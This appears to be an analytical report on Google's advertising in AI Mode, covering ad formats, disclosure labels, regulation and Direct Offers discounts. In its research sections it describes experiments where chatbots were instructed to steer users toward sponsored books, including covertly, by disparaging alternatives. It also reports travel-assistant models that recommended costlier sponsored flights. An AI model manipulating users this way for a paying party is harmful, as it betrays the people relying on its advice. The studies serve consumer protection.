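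An ad in the middle of an answer reaches people who never scroll to the end, but unlike an ad below the answer, it interrupts the text. Nobody outside Google knows how the company chooses between the two positions.

Two weeks later Patel found ads with no product cards. They were ordinary sentences with links, like the rest of an AI Mode answer, under the word "Sponsored". In *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode*, Schwartz (2026) reports trying a similar query and getting normal ads, set apart below the answer, which suggests Google was showing the new version to only some users. Schwartz thought the text ads looked far too much like unpaid results, but doubted they would attract as many clicks as the usual format, because people tend not to click links in AI answers.

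These may have been the Conversational Discovery ads that Google announced in May. Google had described roughly this kind of ad, made of AI-written sentences about a product, and the label and timing also fit. But Schwartz doesn't make the connection and treats the ads as a new test.

### After follow-up questions

On 28 October 2026 Google announced the US launch of multiturn ads (a turn is one question and its answer). Google told Schwartz that the ads "show up on responses to follow-up user queries", and according to its help page, they can appear "directly within or alongside" the answers. In an example from *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026), someone asks AI Mode about laptops, then asks it to narrow the choice to models under $1,000, and may see ads again with the second answer.

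In *Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads*, Schwartz (2026) tested this in the conversation about foldable phones, nine days after the announcement. Rijo describes the screenshot in detail from top to bottom.

The ads appeared below AI Mode's answer, which gave prices for the five phones it recommended, compared them in a table, and ended with questions, including "Are you currently using an iPhone or an Android?" Between the answer and the ads were the standard warning that AI can make mistakes and a row of feedback icons. The four ad cards shared one "Sponsored" label and the heading "You might consider these related products:".

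| Advertised phone | Price | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Motorola Razr+ (2025), 256GB | $599.99, down from $999.99 | Motorola |
| Samsung Galaxy Z Fold 8, 256GB | $1,599.99 | Samsung |
| Samsung Galaxy Z Fold 8 Ultra, 256GB | $2,099.99 | Samsung |
| Samsung Galaxy Z Fold 8, 1TB | $2,199.99 | Samsung |

Samsung had three of the four places, so Google evidently doesn't limit a seller to one card per block. One of its cards repeated a phone from the answer at the same price, $1,599.99. A shopper who had read the answer would learn little from that card except where to click to buy the phone. The Motorola was by far the cheapest phone on the screen, but its rating was only 3.6 stars, from 15 reviews.

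Schwartz replied, mentioning a love of iPhones and asking about a case for the iPhone Duo. The answer listed two of Apple's own cases, at $79 and $129. A second sponsored block followed, again with four cards. One was for a Vyrloom case at $45.99, cheaper than either of Apple's.

The two questions produced eight ads. Before multiturn ads, the same conversation would presumably have produced four. Schwartz also saw ads at the third and fourth follow-ups, although the published screenshot covers only the first two turns. Rijo notes that an aggregator, PPC News Feed, later called the ads "fully operational in the U.S." The aggregator was repeating Schwartz's report, so this adds no evidence. The test establishes that the ads were live, but how often they appear in ordinary conversations is still unknown.

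Multiturn ads also give Google a financial interest in keeping a shopping conversation going, which it didn't have when ads followed only the first answer. When AI Mode asks whether someone uses an iPhone or an Android phone, the reply helps it give better advice. The reply also leads to another answer, where Google has more room for ads and a clearer idea of what to advertise. There is no evidence that Google has AI Mode ask questions for this reason, and a good shop assistant would ask the same thing.

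### Ads from local retailers

On 12 November Gabe posted two screenshots of a conversation about FootJoy golf shoes. *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) describes them in detail. The answer discussed a waterproof leather shoe with replaceable spikes. Like the answer about phones, it ended with a request for the person's preferences, including men's or women's sizes, a wide fit, and spikes or no spikes.

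The sponsored block came directly after these questions. Its heading read like a continuation of the conversation: "If you're exploring these walking models, here are some options available from local retailers." Google had not announced this type of ad block.

| Advertised shoe | Seller | Price | Earlier price | Location on the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's Hyperflex, previous season | DICK'S Sporting Goods | $139.99 | $189.99 | Fairless Hills |
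| Men's Flex 2025 | Golf Galaxy | $89.98 | $109.99 | Langhorne |
| Men's FJ Quantum, previous season | Golf Headquarters | $119.95 | $169.95 | None |
| Men's Hyperflex | Worldwide Golf Shops | $139.95 | $189.95 | None |

Fairless Hills and Langhorne are both in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. Golf Headquarters and Worldwide Golf Shops may also have had shops nearby that the cards left out, or Google's software may have written one heading for the whole block without checking that it was true of every card. The screenshots don't show which explanation is right. The heading implies that there are four nearby shops, but the cards identify only two, so a shopper who wants to try on shoes that afternoon has to click to find out about the others. Under the usual arrangement, the retailer pays for that click whether or not it has a shop in the area.

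It is also unclear what triggers a local pack. Google has a reason to show one, since location is among the attributes AI Mode shoppers ask about most, but the user doesn't ask for a nearby shop in the visible part of the conversation. The software may have used the device's location.

All four shoes were on sale, at discounts of 18% to 29%. These are reductions on ordinary product cards, separate from Direct Offers.

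The answer's sources appeared below the ads. Oddly, each source card bore Google's name and logo rather than those of a shop, a magazine or FootJoy, because the information came from the Shopping Graph, Google's database of products, prices, stock and reviews. One card began "Our softest foam combined with premium leather", which is evidently the manufacturer's wording, so the source contained advertising copy even though nobody had bought an ad there.

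Clicking one of these source cards opened a product panel with more sponsored stores, so a reader checking where AI Mode got its facts would see another set of ads. A second analyst cited by Rijo counted four separate ad placements in a single response.

Gabe read the screenshots as a sign that Google was "pushing more ads there like we know they have to". Two weeks earlier, Alphabet had told investors that AI Mode earned less than ordinary search and would show more ads. The timing is consistent with Gabe's reading, but Rijo points out that sponsored stores had been around since March, so at least that part of the display was not a response to the October results.

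### When an ad comes too early

Before the February announcements, Google's Taylor said that people in AI Mode have longer back-and-forth conversations, and that an ad shown too early in one can feel "intrusive" and create "a trust problem" (PPC Land, 2026). On an ordinary results page people search, look and leave, but in a conversation they may spend the first few questions working out what they need. At that stage Google can only guess which ad would be relevant, and showing one may make people wonder whether the advice is a sales pitch.

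In Schwartz's test, ads followed both the first and second answers. Google could have used the new multiturn format to keep ads off the first answer and show them after the third or fourth instead, but in this test the format added ads without delaying any.

The test also illustrates Taylor's point. AI Mode asked whether the shopper used an iPhone or an Android phone, but Google showed four ads, all for Android phones, before the shopper answered. The shopper turned out to love iPhones. The golf-shoe answer has the same flaw. Google advertised four pairs of men's shoes while AI Mode was still asking about men's or women's sizes, although something earlier in that conversation may have justified the choice.

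Google could reply that "early" should refer to the stage of the purchase, not the number of questions asked. Someone who opens with "which foldable phone should I get" already intends to buy a phone, so an ad for one hardly intrudes. This argument is fair and fits Google's condition that a search must have commercial relevance. It is less convincing for someone who asks how to clean a green pool and sees ads for pool vacuums. Sponsored stores fit Taylor's argument best, because they appear only after the shopper has chosen a product.

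When Google announced multiturn ads, it said its research showed that people were "comfortable with ads in AI Mode" and found them highly relevant. It also said people clicked sponsored and unpaid items in AI Mode's product lists at similar rates. Google published no figures with either claim, and neither concerns when the ads appear. To test Taylor's argument, Google would have to show ads to some people after the first answer and to others only after a later one, then compare how much each group trusted the advice and how many came back. Google has the users and software to do this and may well have done so, but it has not released any results.

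The similar click rates are also hard to interpret. They could mean that people find the ads as useful as the unpaid products, or that they don't notice which products are ads. The comparison covers only product lists. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries & Multiturn Ads*, asked about the text links, which have no pictures to attract attention, but Google's post doesn't address this.

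### Countries

Google first tested ads in AI Mode in May 2025 and announced them only for the US until 28 October 2026, when it extended them to Australia, Canada, India, Kenya, Malaysia, New Zealand, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines and Singapore. That brought the total to eleven of the more than 200 countries and territories where AI Mode is available.

Rijo worked out that Google had already begun showing ads in AI Overviews in the same ten countries, plus Indonesia, in December 2025. Google appears to be using AI Overviews as a trial run for ads, with AI Mode following about ten months later. The expansion covers English only, according to *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode To 10+ Countries, Adds Multiturn Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). Multiturn ads remain limited to the US, so people in the ten new countries should for now see ads only with the first answer.

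Google also promised to add more places before the end of 2026, "including Brazil, Mexico, and the United Kingdom". As of early December 2026, there were no known reports that the ads had started in any of the three. Google may have started them without an announcement, since it made the December 2025 expansion by editing a help page, without a blog post. The United Kingdom should be the simplest to add because Google already runs the ads in English. Most people in Brazil and Mexico search in Portuguese or Spanish, so Google will have to support those languages or reach only a small part of each market.

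No member of the European Union is on either list. In 2025, after a slide from a Google presentation led to rumors of a European launch, Google told Search Engine Roundtable that it had "not disclosed any plans to bring ads in AI Mode to the EU". The October announcement didn't change that, although the word "including" leaves room for other countries.

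## Whether people can tell the ads from the answers

Ads in AI Mode could mislead readers who don't notice that a company paid for a listing. They could also mislead readers by changing the advice itself, for example if AI Mode recommends a phone because its maker advertises. A clear label can solve the first problem but does little about the second, because readers who know that one card is an ad still can't see what the answer would have been without advertisers.

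Google promises to label every ad "Sponsored", and at a briefing for advertisers in January 2026 it said that ads don't influence the core answer, Tech Brew (2026) reported. People outside Google would find the second claim hard to check because AI models' answers vary from one attempt to the next. A fair test would repeat the same questions many times while a group of advertisers switched their campaigns on and off. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

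### Google's "independent" explainer

Conversational Discovery ads and Highlighted Answers are the ads that most resemble answers, because Gemini writes an "independent AI explainer" for each. Google told advertisers that this explainer "ensures transparency and builds trust".

The explainer's wording is independent of the advertiser but not of Google, which sells the ad. Both affect which products get an explainer, because a company has to advertise its product and Google's ad system has to select the ad. A language app whose maker doesn't advertise gets no explainer, even if it is better than the advertised ones.

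Google's announcement also describes an explainer for AI-powered Shopping ads, a related format for ordinary search. In these ads, Gemini writes a text "highlighting why your product may be the right choice". This is a sales pitch, and Google doesn't call it independent. But Gemini writes both kinds of explainer, and both appear under a "Sponsored" label, so a shopper who sees both can hardly know that only one is supposed to be an evaluation.

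Google has a reason to keep the explainers honest, since people who buy a bad app on Gemini's advice may not ask it again. Google could show how honest the explainers are in practice by publishing the instructions Gemini follows, or a count of how often explainers mention a drawback. It doesn't appear to have published either.

### Ads beside an answer and ads woven into it

Long before AI chatbots, researchers found that people often fail to recognize ads that resemble the content around them. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026), a paper about ads disguised as news articles, cites a study of 800 adults in which only 9% recognized such "native" ads. Recognizing one made people trust the publisher less. The paper also cites research in which people struggled to tell Google's search ads from its unpaid results because the labels were unclear.

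An AI answer can carry ads as separate units or within its own wording. A separate unit, such as a product card with its own label, can leave the answer unchanged. An ad woven into the answer promotes a product in the same sentences that inform the reader. To spot a separate ad, the reader has to notice a label, while spotting a woven-in ad means noticing a slant in the writing, so a result for one kind doesn't carry over to the other. Most of the ads that people have found in AI Mode are separate units, although some sit in the middle of an answer.

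In an early experiment, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied 179 people using a chatbot that wove personalized ads into its responses. According to *LLMAdBench* (2026), a paper on how people judge ads in AI answers, the participants often failed to recognize the ads and sometimes preferred the responses that didn't disclose them.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Liao, Sun and Evans, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Google's products, a test of sponsored content in AI Overviews. The researchers assigned 303 people among eight conditions, which combined four ad positions with the presence or absence of a disclosure. People were less likely to recognize an ad placed within the Overview, even when it carried a disclosure. Lower recognition was also associated with a stronger intention to buy.

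That last finding suggests that an advertiser gains when people miss the label, which is uncomfortable for Google. It should be treated with some caution, though, because each of the eight combinations had only about 38 people, and the conference abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size. The researchers assigned the disclosures and positions at random, but they couldn't assign recognition, so the link between recognizing an ad and wanting the product is a correlation. The study also measured what people said they intended to buy rather than actual purchases.

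### The book experiment

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested both arrangements and measured what people actually chose. In January and February 2026, they asked 2,012 regular eBook readers in the US to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495, which they expected to receive afterward. Software marked one in five books at random as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

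Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which showed books in a row they could swipe through. One version of the chatbot put sponsored books first in the row but described every book neutrally. In three other versions, the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. In one of these they added a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in another they also told the model to hide its attempts to persuade.

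| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first, no label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions, no label | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuades, no label | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuades, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

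Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference. The 4.4-point gap between the first two rows could easily be chance. Telling the model to persuade added another 34 points, and the five models didn't differ significantly in how well they persuaded.

Participants who said they hadn't noticed any bias got a detection score of zero. The rest named the books they thought the system had favored, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot without labels noticed any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it favored.

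Participants in the first two rows scored low, but they had almost nothing to detect. They saw no labels or sales talk, only a random selection of books near the top. The 35.1% in the labeled version is not the share of people who saw the labels, because a participant could read "Sponsored" on a book, take it for granted, and still answer that the chatbot wasn't biased.

In the result the paper emphasizes most, 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored book when shown the labels and warning, against 61.2% without them, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the effect between a 12-point reduction and a 1-point increase, so the data fit a moderately useful label as well as a useless one. The two groups also took part about two weeks apart, in separate studies, which makes the comparison a little weaker than one within a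 single study. The experiment does show that, at least for these books, labels left the share of sponsored choices far above the 20% expected by chance.

After choosing, each participant could swap the book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept their book, with no significant difference among the groups, so people valued the books a chatbot had persuaded them to choose about as much as others valued theirs. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups. It fell by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and barely changed among search page users. People apparently mind being steered by a chatbot more than by a ranking, though most who had kept their book did not change their minds.

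Salvi and colleagues read this as a sign that the persuasion produced real conviction, but the choice of products could also explain it. They built the catalog from Goodreads lists of the decade's best books, priced from $2.99 to $10, so even a random sponsored book was probably good and accepting it cost little. The result might not hold when an ad pushes people toward a phone that costs $600 more, and the paper lists its use of a single product type as a limitation.

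### How payment can change the advice

The transcripts from the book experiment also show in detail how the models slanted their answers. The models praised sponsored books warmly and tailored their pitch to the reader much more often for these books than for others. They rarely made outright false claims. The two habits most closely associated with people choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats to the other books and describing them in flat, unappealing terms.

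A reader is unlikely to spot this. If a chatbot describes one novel in a lively paragraph and another in a dull sentence, every word may be true, and a "Sponsored" label on the first novel reveals nothing about why the second sounds boring. (The models chose these tactics themselves in each conversation, so the experiment doesn't establish that the tactics caused the choices.)

Models also slant their advice when a company merely nudges them instead of ordering them to persuade. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) follows up a study by Wu and colleagues in which 23 leading models acted as travel assistants for a company that nudged them toward sponsored flights. Most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The newer paper tested twelve models to find defenses that an ordinary user could manage. The best defense, a short request for a neutral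 comparison table, cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models.

These tests involved models and no human shoppers, so they show what a company could get a model to do but not what Google does. A company wouldn't even need to instruct its main model. *LLMAdBench* describes separate software, PILA, that rewrites a finished answer to include sponsored content.

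The book experiment suggests that different kinds of ads in AI Mode would have different effects. Product cards below an answer are most like the setup in which a neutral chatbot put sponsored books first, which had a small effect. Google's cards are labeled, unlike those books, and come after the advice instead of before it, so their effect should, if anything, be smaller.

A Highlighted Answer is closer to the labeled persuasive chatbot, since Gemini writes about a paid product among the recommendations. But 55.5% is probably too high an estimate even for this format. The chatbot in the experiment was instructed to persuade and could disparage every competing book. As far as anyone outside Google knows, Gemini has no such instructions, and its explainer covers the advertised product while the rest of the list stays unpaid. If Google's claim about the core answer is true, its advertisers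 can't use the most effective tactic in the experiment, though a "Sponsored" label wouldn't reveal it if the claim were false.

A "Sponsored" label shows who paid for a text, but readers may also need to know that the text is meant to persuade them. In July 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested disclosures on people in the UK who discussed an issue with a chatbot designed to change their minds. One group saw only an "AI-generated" label, while another was told that the chatbot intended to persuade them. Disclosing the intent made the chatbot less persuasive. However, the experiment concerned opinions rather than purchases, and the one group in the book experiment that received a warning showed no clear benefit from it.

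Evidence on trust is thinner than evidence on choice. In an April 2025 survey of 48 people, reported in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, 64.6% of respondents (31 people) considered ads in AI answers unacceptable and 4.2% (two people) considered them acceptable. More than a third of the responses mentioned trust or objectivity, including the fear of hidden ads. The sample was small, however, and most respondents were judging an idea they had not yet seen in use.

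### Paid and unpaid products in one row

In late May 2026, the e-commerce analyst Juozas Kaziukenas shared a screenshot of a sponsored listing in AI Mode that resembled the unpaid results around it. MediaPost's *Google 'Sponsored' Ads Emerge In AI Mode* identifies the listing as one of the new Highlighted Answers and reports his argument that ads in the middle of a conversation influence how people read the answer. PPC Land added that people on Facebook or Instagram generally know that advertising pays for the service, whereas AI Mode looks like an information assistant.

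The other sighting came in October, when Sachin Patel, who had earlier found the text-link ads, posted screenshots of product results under a single line that read "Sponsored" and "All products". In another version the line read only "All products". Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products*, wrote that he wasn't sure from the screenshots whether the products under "All products" were ads.

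A Google spokesperson confirmed the experiment and told Schwartz that shopping ads can appear in the same carousel as unpaid products when a query is commercially relevant. The spokesperson said all sponsored listings have the "Sponsored" label, but that doesn't settle whether the label is on each paid card or only in the shared heading. If it is only in the heading, even a careful shopper can tell that some of the products are ads but not which ones.

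Schwartz has written about search ads almost daily for years, so if he was confused, other people probably will be too. But he was looking at still pictures, and someone using the live page might have seen more. Google has mixed ads with unpaid results on ordinary search pages since 2023, so the idea isn't new.

The test is also further reason to doubt Google's claim, made the day before Schwartz's article, that people click sponsored and unpaid products at similar rates. Products that look the same in the same row should get similar clicks whether or not the ads are good. Google also hasn't said which layouts the claim covers.

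### The survey behind the 75% figure

Google's claim about "faster, more confident decisions" is based on a survey it commissioned from the polling company Ipsos. One weakness of the survey is that it sampled existing users, and the footnote to Google's post shows at least one other.

Ipsos carried out the survey in December 2025, five months before Google announced the formats that the figure was meant to support. At that time, Google had launched ads in AI Mode only in the US, so respondents in 24 of the 25 countries surveyed were describing a product without ads. Ipsos didn't weight the average by population, so a small country can count as much as a large one.

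The list of countries also includes France, but Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, dates the French launch to 22 July 2026, seven months after the survey. Google doesn't explain what the French respondents were using.

Even with a perfect sample, the wording would be a problem, because it combines "faster" and "more confident", and neither means that people chose well. In the book experiment, people who had used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than those who had used the search page, but no more confident that the book was right for them. The 75% is best read as a sign that regular users like Google's AI search, and it doesn't show whether they can recognize an ad there.

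### OpenAI, Anthropic and the Gemini app

OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026 and promised at the time that the ads wouldn't influence its answers. By October its ad program had reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

EconoTimes also reports that one system writes ChatGPT's reply while another finds ads. The ad system turns the context of the conversation into search queries, and a language model picks candidate ads based on the chat. According to the article, the systems are separate so that a slow or broken ad service doesn't delay the reply. The separation is also consistent with the promise that ads don't influence answers, because information flows from the conversation to the ads. But neither this design nor Google's assurance proves that the promise is kept, because a company could separate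 the two systems and still train the one that writes answers to favor topics that sell.

ChatGPT's ads have so far appeared further from the text of the answer than Google's. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced a new visual format that shows product pictures with a "Learn more" button. In one example, the ad appears while the user waits for ChatGPT to generate an image. Google, by contrast, sells places inside a list of recommendations. Kaziukenas called it "inevitable" that OpenAI would move ads from the bottom of the response into the response itself.

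Anthropic, by contrast, said in February 2026 that its chatbot, Claude, would remain free of ads and of product placements that users hadn't asked for, and it ran Super Bowl commercials that mocked advertising in chatbots. Its policy is the only one of these that removes both worries, but it is also easier for Anthropic to adopt than for Google, whose search business has long depended on advertising.

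Google's position on ads in its Gemini app has changed since February, when Schindler said the company wasn't rushing. Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, reported on 5 December that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, is recruiting an engineering director to develop ads for the app. The job listing describes using the context of several messages in a chat to match people with relevant ads. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, reported that Google later made the job title less explicit but kept the description of the advertising work. A vacancy for a director suggests that the work is at an early stage, and Google hasn't announced a launch or said what the ads would look like.

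### Disclosure rules

In all three of the main Western jurisdictions, companies have to make advertising recognizable, and the rules are older than AI search.

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Its 2015 policy on ads that imitate other content treats an ad as deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about its commercial nature. In 2013, FTC staff wrote to search companies, including Google, that they should distinguish paid results from unpaid ones with clear labels and visual cues, and that this would still apply as search changed. Because the FTC considers the overall impression an ad makes on ordinary people, an ad labeled "Sponsored" can still be deceptive. Experiments like that of Liao and colleagues could help in judging such ads, because they measure whether people recognize an ad that has a disclosure.

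European Union law is more specific. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, as amended in 2019, prohibits search results that don't clearly disclose paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. A row that mixed paid and unpaid products under one unclear heading would be an obvious test case for this rule, although Google hasn't launched AI Mode ads in the EU. The EU's AI Act has also had a transparency rule in force since August 2026, but it requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, so AI Mode could satisfy it without mentioning advertisers.

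In the UK, the code enforced by the Advertising Standards Authority requires marketing to be obviously identifiable as marketing.

All these rules concern whether people can recognize an ad, and none requires a company to show that its label reduces the ad's influence. A persuasive chatbot with labels like those in the book experiment might well comply even if more than half its users still chose what it was promoting.

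### Competition rules and AI Mode

Competition law comes closer to addressing the second worry, because it restricts how a search engine ranks results. The EU's Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from ranking their own services above similar ones from other companies. On 23 July 2026, the European Commission fined Google €460 million for doing this on Google Search (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The rest of the €890 million concerned Google's app store. The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply.

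The EU decision covers nine Google services, one of which includes the units that show product ads and free product listings. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) describes the decision's test, which is met when Google offers something distinct from the search engine itself, other companies offer something similar that also appears in the results, and Google treats its own version better. A shopping unit counts as distinct if people can use it to filter and compare offers on the results page with a view to buying. It can also count if Google fills it from a preselected pool of sources instead of searching all websites.

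AI Mode's product panels seem to fit that description fairly well, because shoppers can compare prices and sellers in them and the information comes largely from data that retailers upload. But this is an inference from the Commission's reasoning, and the Commission made no finding about AI Mode or AI Overviews. It noted that Google had proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to both, and said the discussions would continue.

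The UK rule addresses the link between advertising and unpaid answers most directly. The Competition and Markets Authority published its *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* on 17 June 2026. The notice bars Google from considering whether a publisher "has chosen to advertise on Google" when it ranks unpaid results, including those within AI Mode. It defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, which would include a shop. So Google would break the rule if AI Mode ranked a shoe shop's unpaid listing higher because the shop bought ads.

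The same notice excludes paid results, so it doesn't affect how Google labels, prices or places ads. It also requires Google to apply the same objective criteria to its own services as to equivalent services from other companies, with an exemption of up to six months for new features. Google must report to the CMA on its compliance, so the regulator can check the claim about the core answer in a way that shoppers and advertisers can't.

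The US has no general rule of this kind, and someone who objected to Google favoring its own services would have to bring an antitrust case.

As of early December 2026, no regulator had publicly announced action over the ads in AI Mode. Most cases involving Google's AI answers concern publishers' objections to how Google uses their work. Five French publishers' groups added evidence to an EU investigation in October. *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) describes an interim order of 8 October that lets news sites withdraw from Google's AI answers without losing their place in ordinary search. The UK's ranking rule takes effect on 17 December 2026, and Google has promised to bring AI Mode ads to the country in the same quarter.

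## How Direct Offers choose a discount for a shopper

Direct Offers is a Google Ads pilot in which a retailer supplies a discount in advance and Google's software selects which shoppers see it. Most ads in AI Mode affect which products and shops a person sees, but Direct Offers can also affect the price.

### From the retailer's settings to the shopper's screen

*New tech and tools for retailers to succeed* (Srinivasan, 2026) explained the pilot with an example when Google launched it on 11 January 2026. A shopper tells AI Mode that they want a modern, stylish rug for a busy dining room, and that it must be easy to clean because they host a lot of dinner parties.

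By then the retailer has already entered the offers it is willing to make, such as 20% off certain rugs, in its campaign settings. Google's Ginny Marvin said that the format works alongside Performance Max and standard Shopping campaigns, and that the AI will never "invent" a deal but relies on the retailer's Merchant Center feed and uploaded promo codes (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google AI Mode Direct Offers Ads & Universal Commerce Protocol*, 2026). Retailers can now also set "value limits". Google's product page for advertisers, *Direct Offers*, presents these as a way to keep deals active "without overspending". Google doesn't define the term there, but it presumably means a cap on the discounts a retailer gives, per order or in total.

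AI Mode finds rugs that suit the request, as it would without the pilot. Google's software then judges whether to add an offer. Marvin named two inputs, "shopper intent and market context", and told retailers they didn't need to guess who needs a discount. According to CEW UK's *Google pilots AI-powered 'Direct Offers' for retailers*, the model uses signals from the shopper's conversation and clicks. For the rug, these might include the mention of dinner parties and a click on a particular design. "Market context" could mean other shops' prices, but that is a guess. Google doesn't appear to have published a full list of signals, or its rule for choosing between two retailers with offers on the same rug.

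If the software selects the offer, it appears with the product under the label "Sponsored deal". At launch, offers appeared only on single-product views, so the first shoppers to see them had probably already chosen a product.

### What the retailer gives up and gains

Suppose the rug sells for $300 and costs the retailer $180 to buy and deliver (all the numbers here are invented). At full price the retailer makes $120. A 20% discount takes $60 off the price and leaves a $60 profit.

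The retailer loses $60 if the shopper would have paid full price, and gains $60 if the shopper would otherwise have left without buying. The offer therefore pays for itself only if at least half the people who use it would not have bought the rug without it. That share rises as margins shrink. If the rug cost the retailer $220, the discount would cut the profit from $80 to $20, and the share would have to be at least three-quarters.

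Suppose 100 people look at the $300 rug, which again costs the retailer $180. Ten will buy it at full price, another eight will buy it only with the discount, and the rest won't buy it.

| Who sees the offer | Rugs sold | Retailer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | $1,200 |
| All 100 people | 18 | $1,080 |
| Only the eight who need it | 18 | $1,680 |
| Only the ten who don't | 10 | $600 |

The same discount can raise profit by 40% or cut it in half, depending on who sees it. Google describes the audience as shoppers who are "ready to buy", which is a little worrying because they are also the most likely to pay full price. Srinivasan partly answers this concern in the post, writing that often "you are only ready to buy if you're getting a great deal". Marvin described the aim more precisely as "incremental conversions", meaning sales that would not have happened otherwise. To find those,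 the software has to estimate how much the discount would raise a shopper's chance of buying, which is harder than estimating how likely the shopper is to buy.

A retailer can count how often people use a promo code, but that count includes people who would have bought without the discount. A proper test would withhold the offer from a random half of the shoppers the software selects and compare sales in the two halves. Google doesn't appear to have published such a test.

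### How Google charges

Google has not published how it charges for Direct Offers. Neither the launch post nor the product page gives a price or a basis for payment, or mentions a commission on the sale. Retailers probably pay as they do for Performance Max and Shopping campaigns, usually by the click, since the format runs alongside them.

If so, the retailer pays for the click as well as the discount. If clicks cost $6 per rug sold, the share of new buyers needed to break even on the $300 rug rises from 50% to 55%, assuming the people who would have bought anyway would have arrived without a paid click.

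If Google were paid by the click, it would also have less reason than the retailer to be selective about who gets a discount. A click from someone who was certain to buy earns Google as much as one from someone who was wavering, and the resulting sale looks just as good in the retailer's report. The $60 that the retailer gave away doesn't appear on its advertising bill. Retailers that noticed the loss would withdraw their offers, so Google has some interest in choosing well, but retailers would need the kind of test described above to notice it.

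### Bundles, checkout and travel

On 20 May 2026 Google announced several changes to the pilot. Retailers would be able to upload giveaways and local coupons as well as discounts, along with a list of eligible products and "guardrails", or limits on what Gemini may do. Gemini would then put together a deal for each search. Adegbola (2026) reported in *Google expands Direct Offers with AI-generated bundles, native checkout and travel deals* that Gemini would base these deals on the shopper's query and browsing behavior. Retailers could also write instructions in AI Brief describing the people they wanted to reach.

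For the dinner-party host, Gemini might combine 20% off the rug with a free nonslip pad. If the pad costs the retailer $15, the profit on the sale drops from $60 to $45. Marvin's assurance that the AI never invents a deal therefore has to be read more narrowly than in January. The retailer still supplies every part of the deal, but Gemini may combine the parts in a way nobody at the retailer has considered. The guardrails have to prevent combinations that lose money.

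Google also moved the offers from the product view into AI Mode's answer, where people see them while still comparing products. The offers now reach more shoppers who might otherwise have bought from another seller, but this placement fits less well with the idea that they are for people who are ready to buy.

Retailers that use UCP can now include a checkout in the offer. Google said travel companies such as Booking and Expedia would "soon" show special offers, including hotel rates, to people planning a trip in AI Mode.

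In May, Google added Chewy, Gap and L'Oréal to the partners it had named in January, such as Petco and Rugs USA. Neither Google nor any of these companies appears to have published results. In its May announcement, Google called the deals "highly relevant" but gave no figures for sales, redemptions or profit.

In May the pilot was still open only to US advertisers. On 7 October, Adegbola (2026) reported in *Google Ads tests new Direct Offer asset for AI Mode promotions* that Google was testing a Direct Offer "asset", a component that advertisers use to show targeted promotions in AI Mode.

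Direct Offers are separate from a feature that Google scheduled for 12 October, which automatically takes coupons from retailers' websites. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google Ads will auto-apply website coupons to some campaigns from October 12*, Google enrolls Search and Performance Max campaigns in that feature by default if they include the advertiser's locations.

### The criticism from Owens and Warren

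Lindsay Owens, head of the progressive economic policy group Groundwork Collaborative, attacked Google's shopping plans on the day of the launch. In posts on X quoted by PPC Land, Owens argued that UCP could create "the ultimate surveillance pricing squeeze" by combining search history, AI conversations and retailers' data. Surveillance pricing means using personal data to charge people different prices for the same thing. Owens also objected to "personalized upselling", which she said would use what people tell a chatbot to "overcharge" them.

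Google replied within two days that the claims about pricing were inaccurate. It said it prohibits merchants from showing higher prices on Google than on their own sites, and that a Direct Offer can lower a price or add extras such as free shipping but "cannot be used to raise prices". It said upselling just means showing people more expensive products that might interest them. Google also told TechCrunch that Business Agent, its chatbot that answers questions for retailers, can't change prices based on a person's data, according to Storyboard18's *Google's AI shopping push sparks consumer backlash over fears of 'surveillance pricing'* (2026).

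The worry about upselling came from Google's public roadmap for UCP, which includes "personalized recommendations and upsells based on user context". Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed this out in a letter to Pichai on 3 February. Warren (2026) asked twelve questions, including how retailers would decide who gets special discounts, whether "user context" would include health data, finances or email, and how people could opt out. She also asked how Google would tell users that Gemini had suggested a product because of an upselling goal or an advertising incentive. She requested a reply by 17 February, but Google doesn't appear to have published one.

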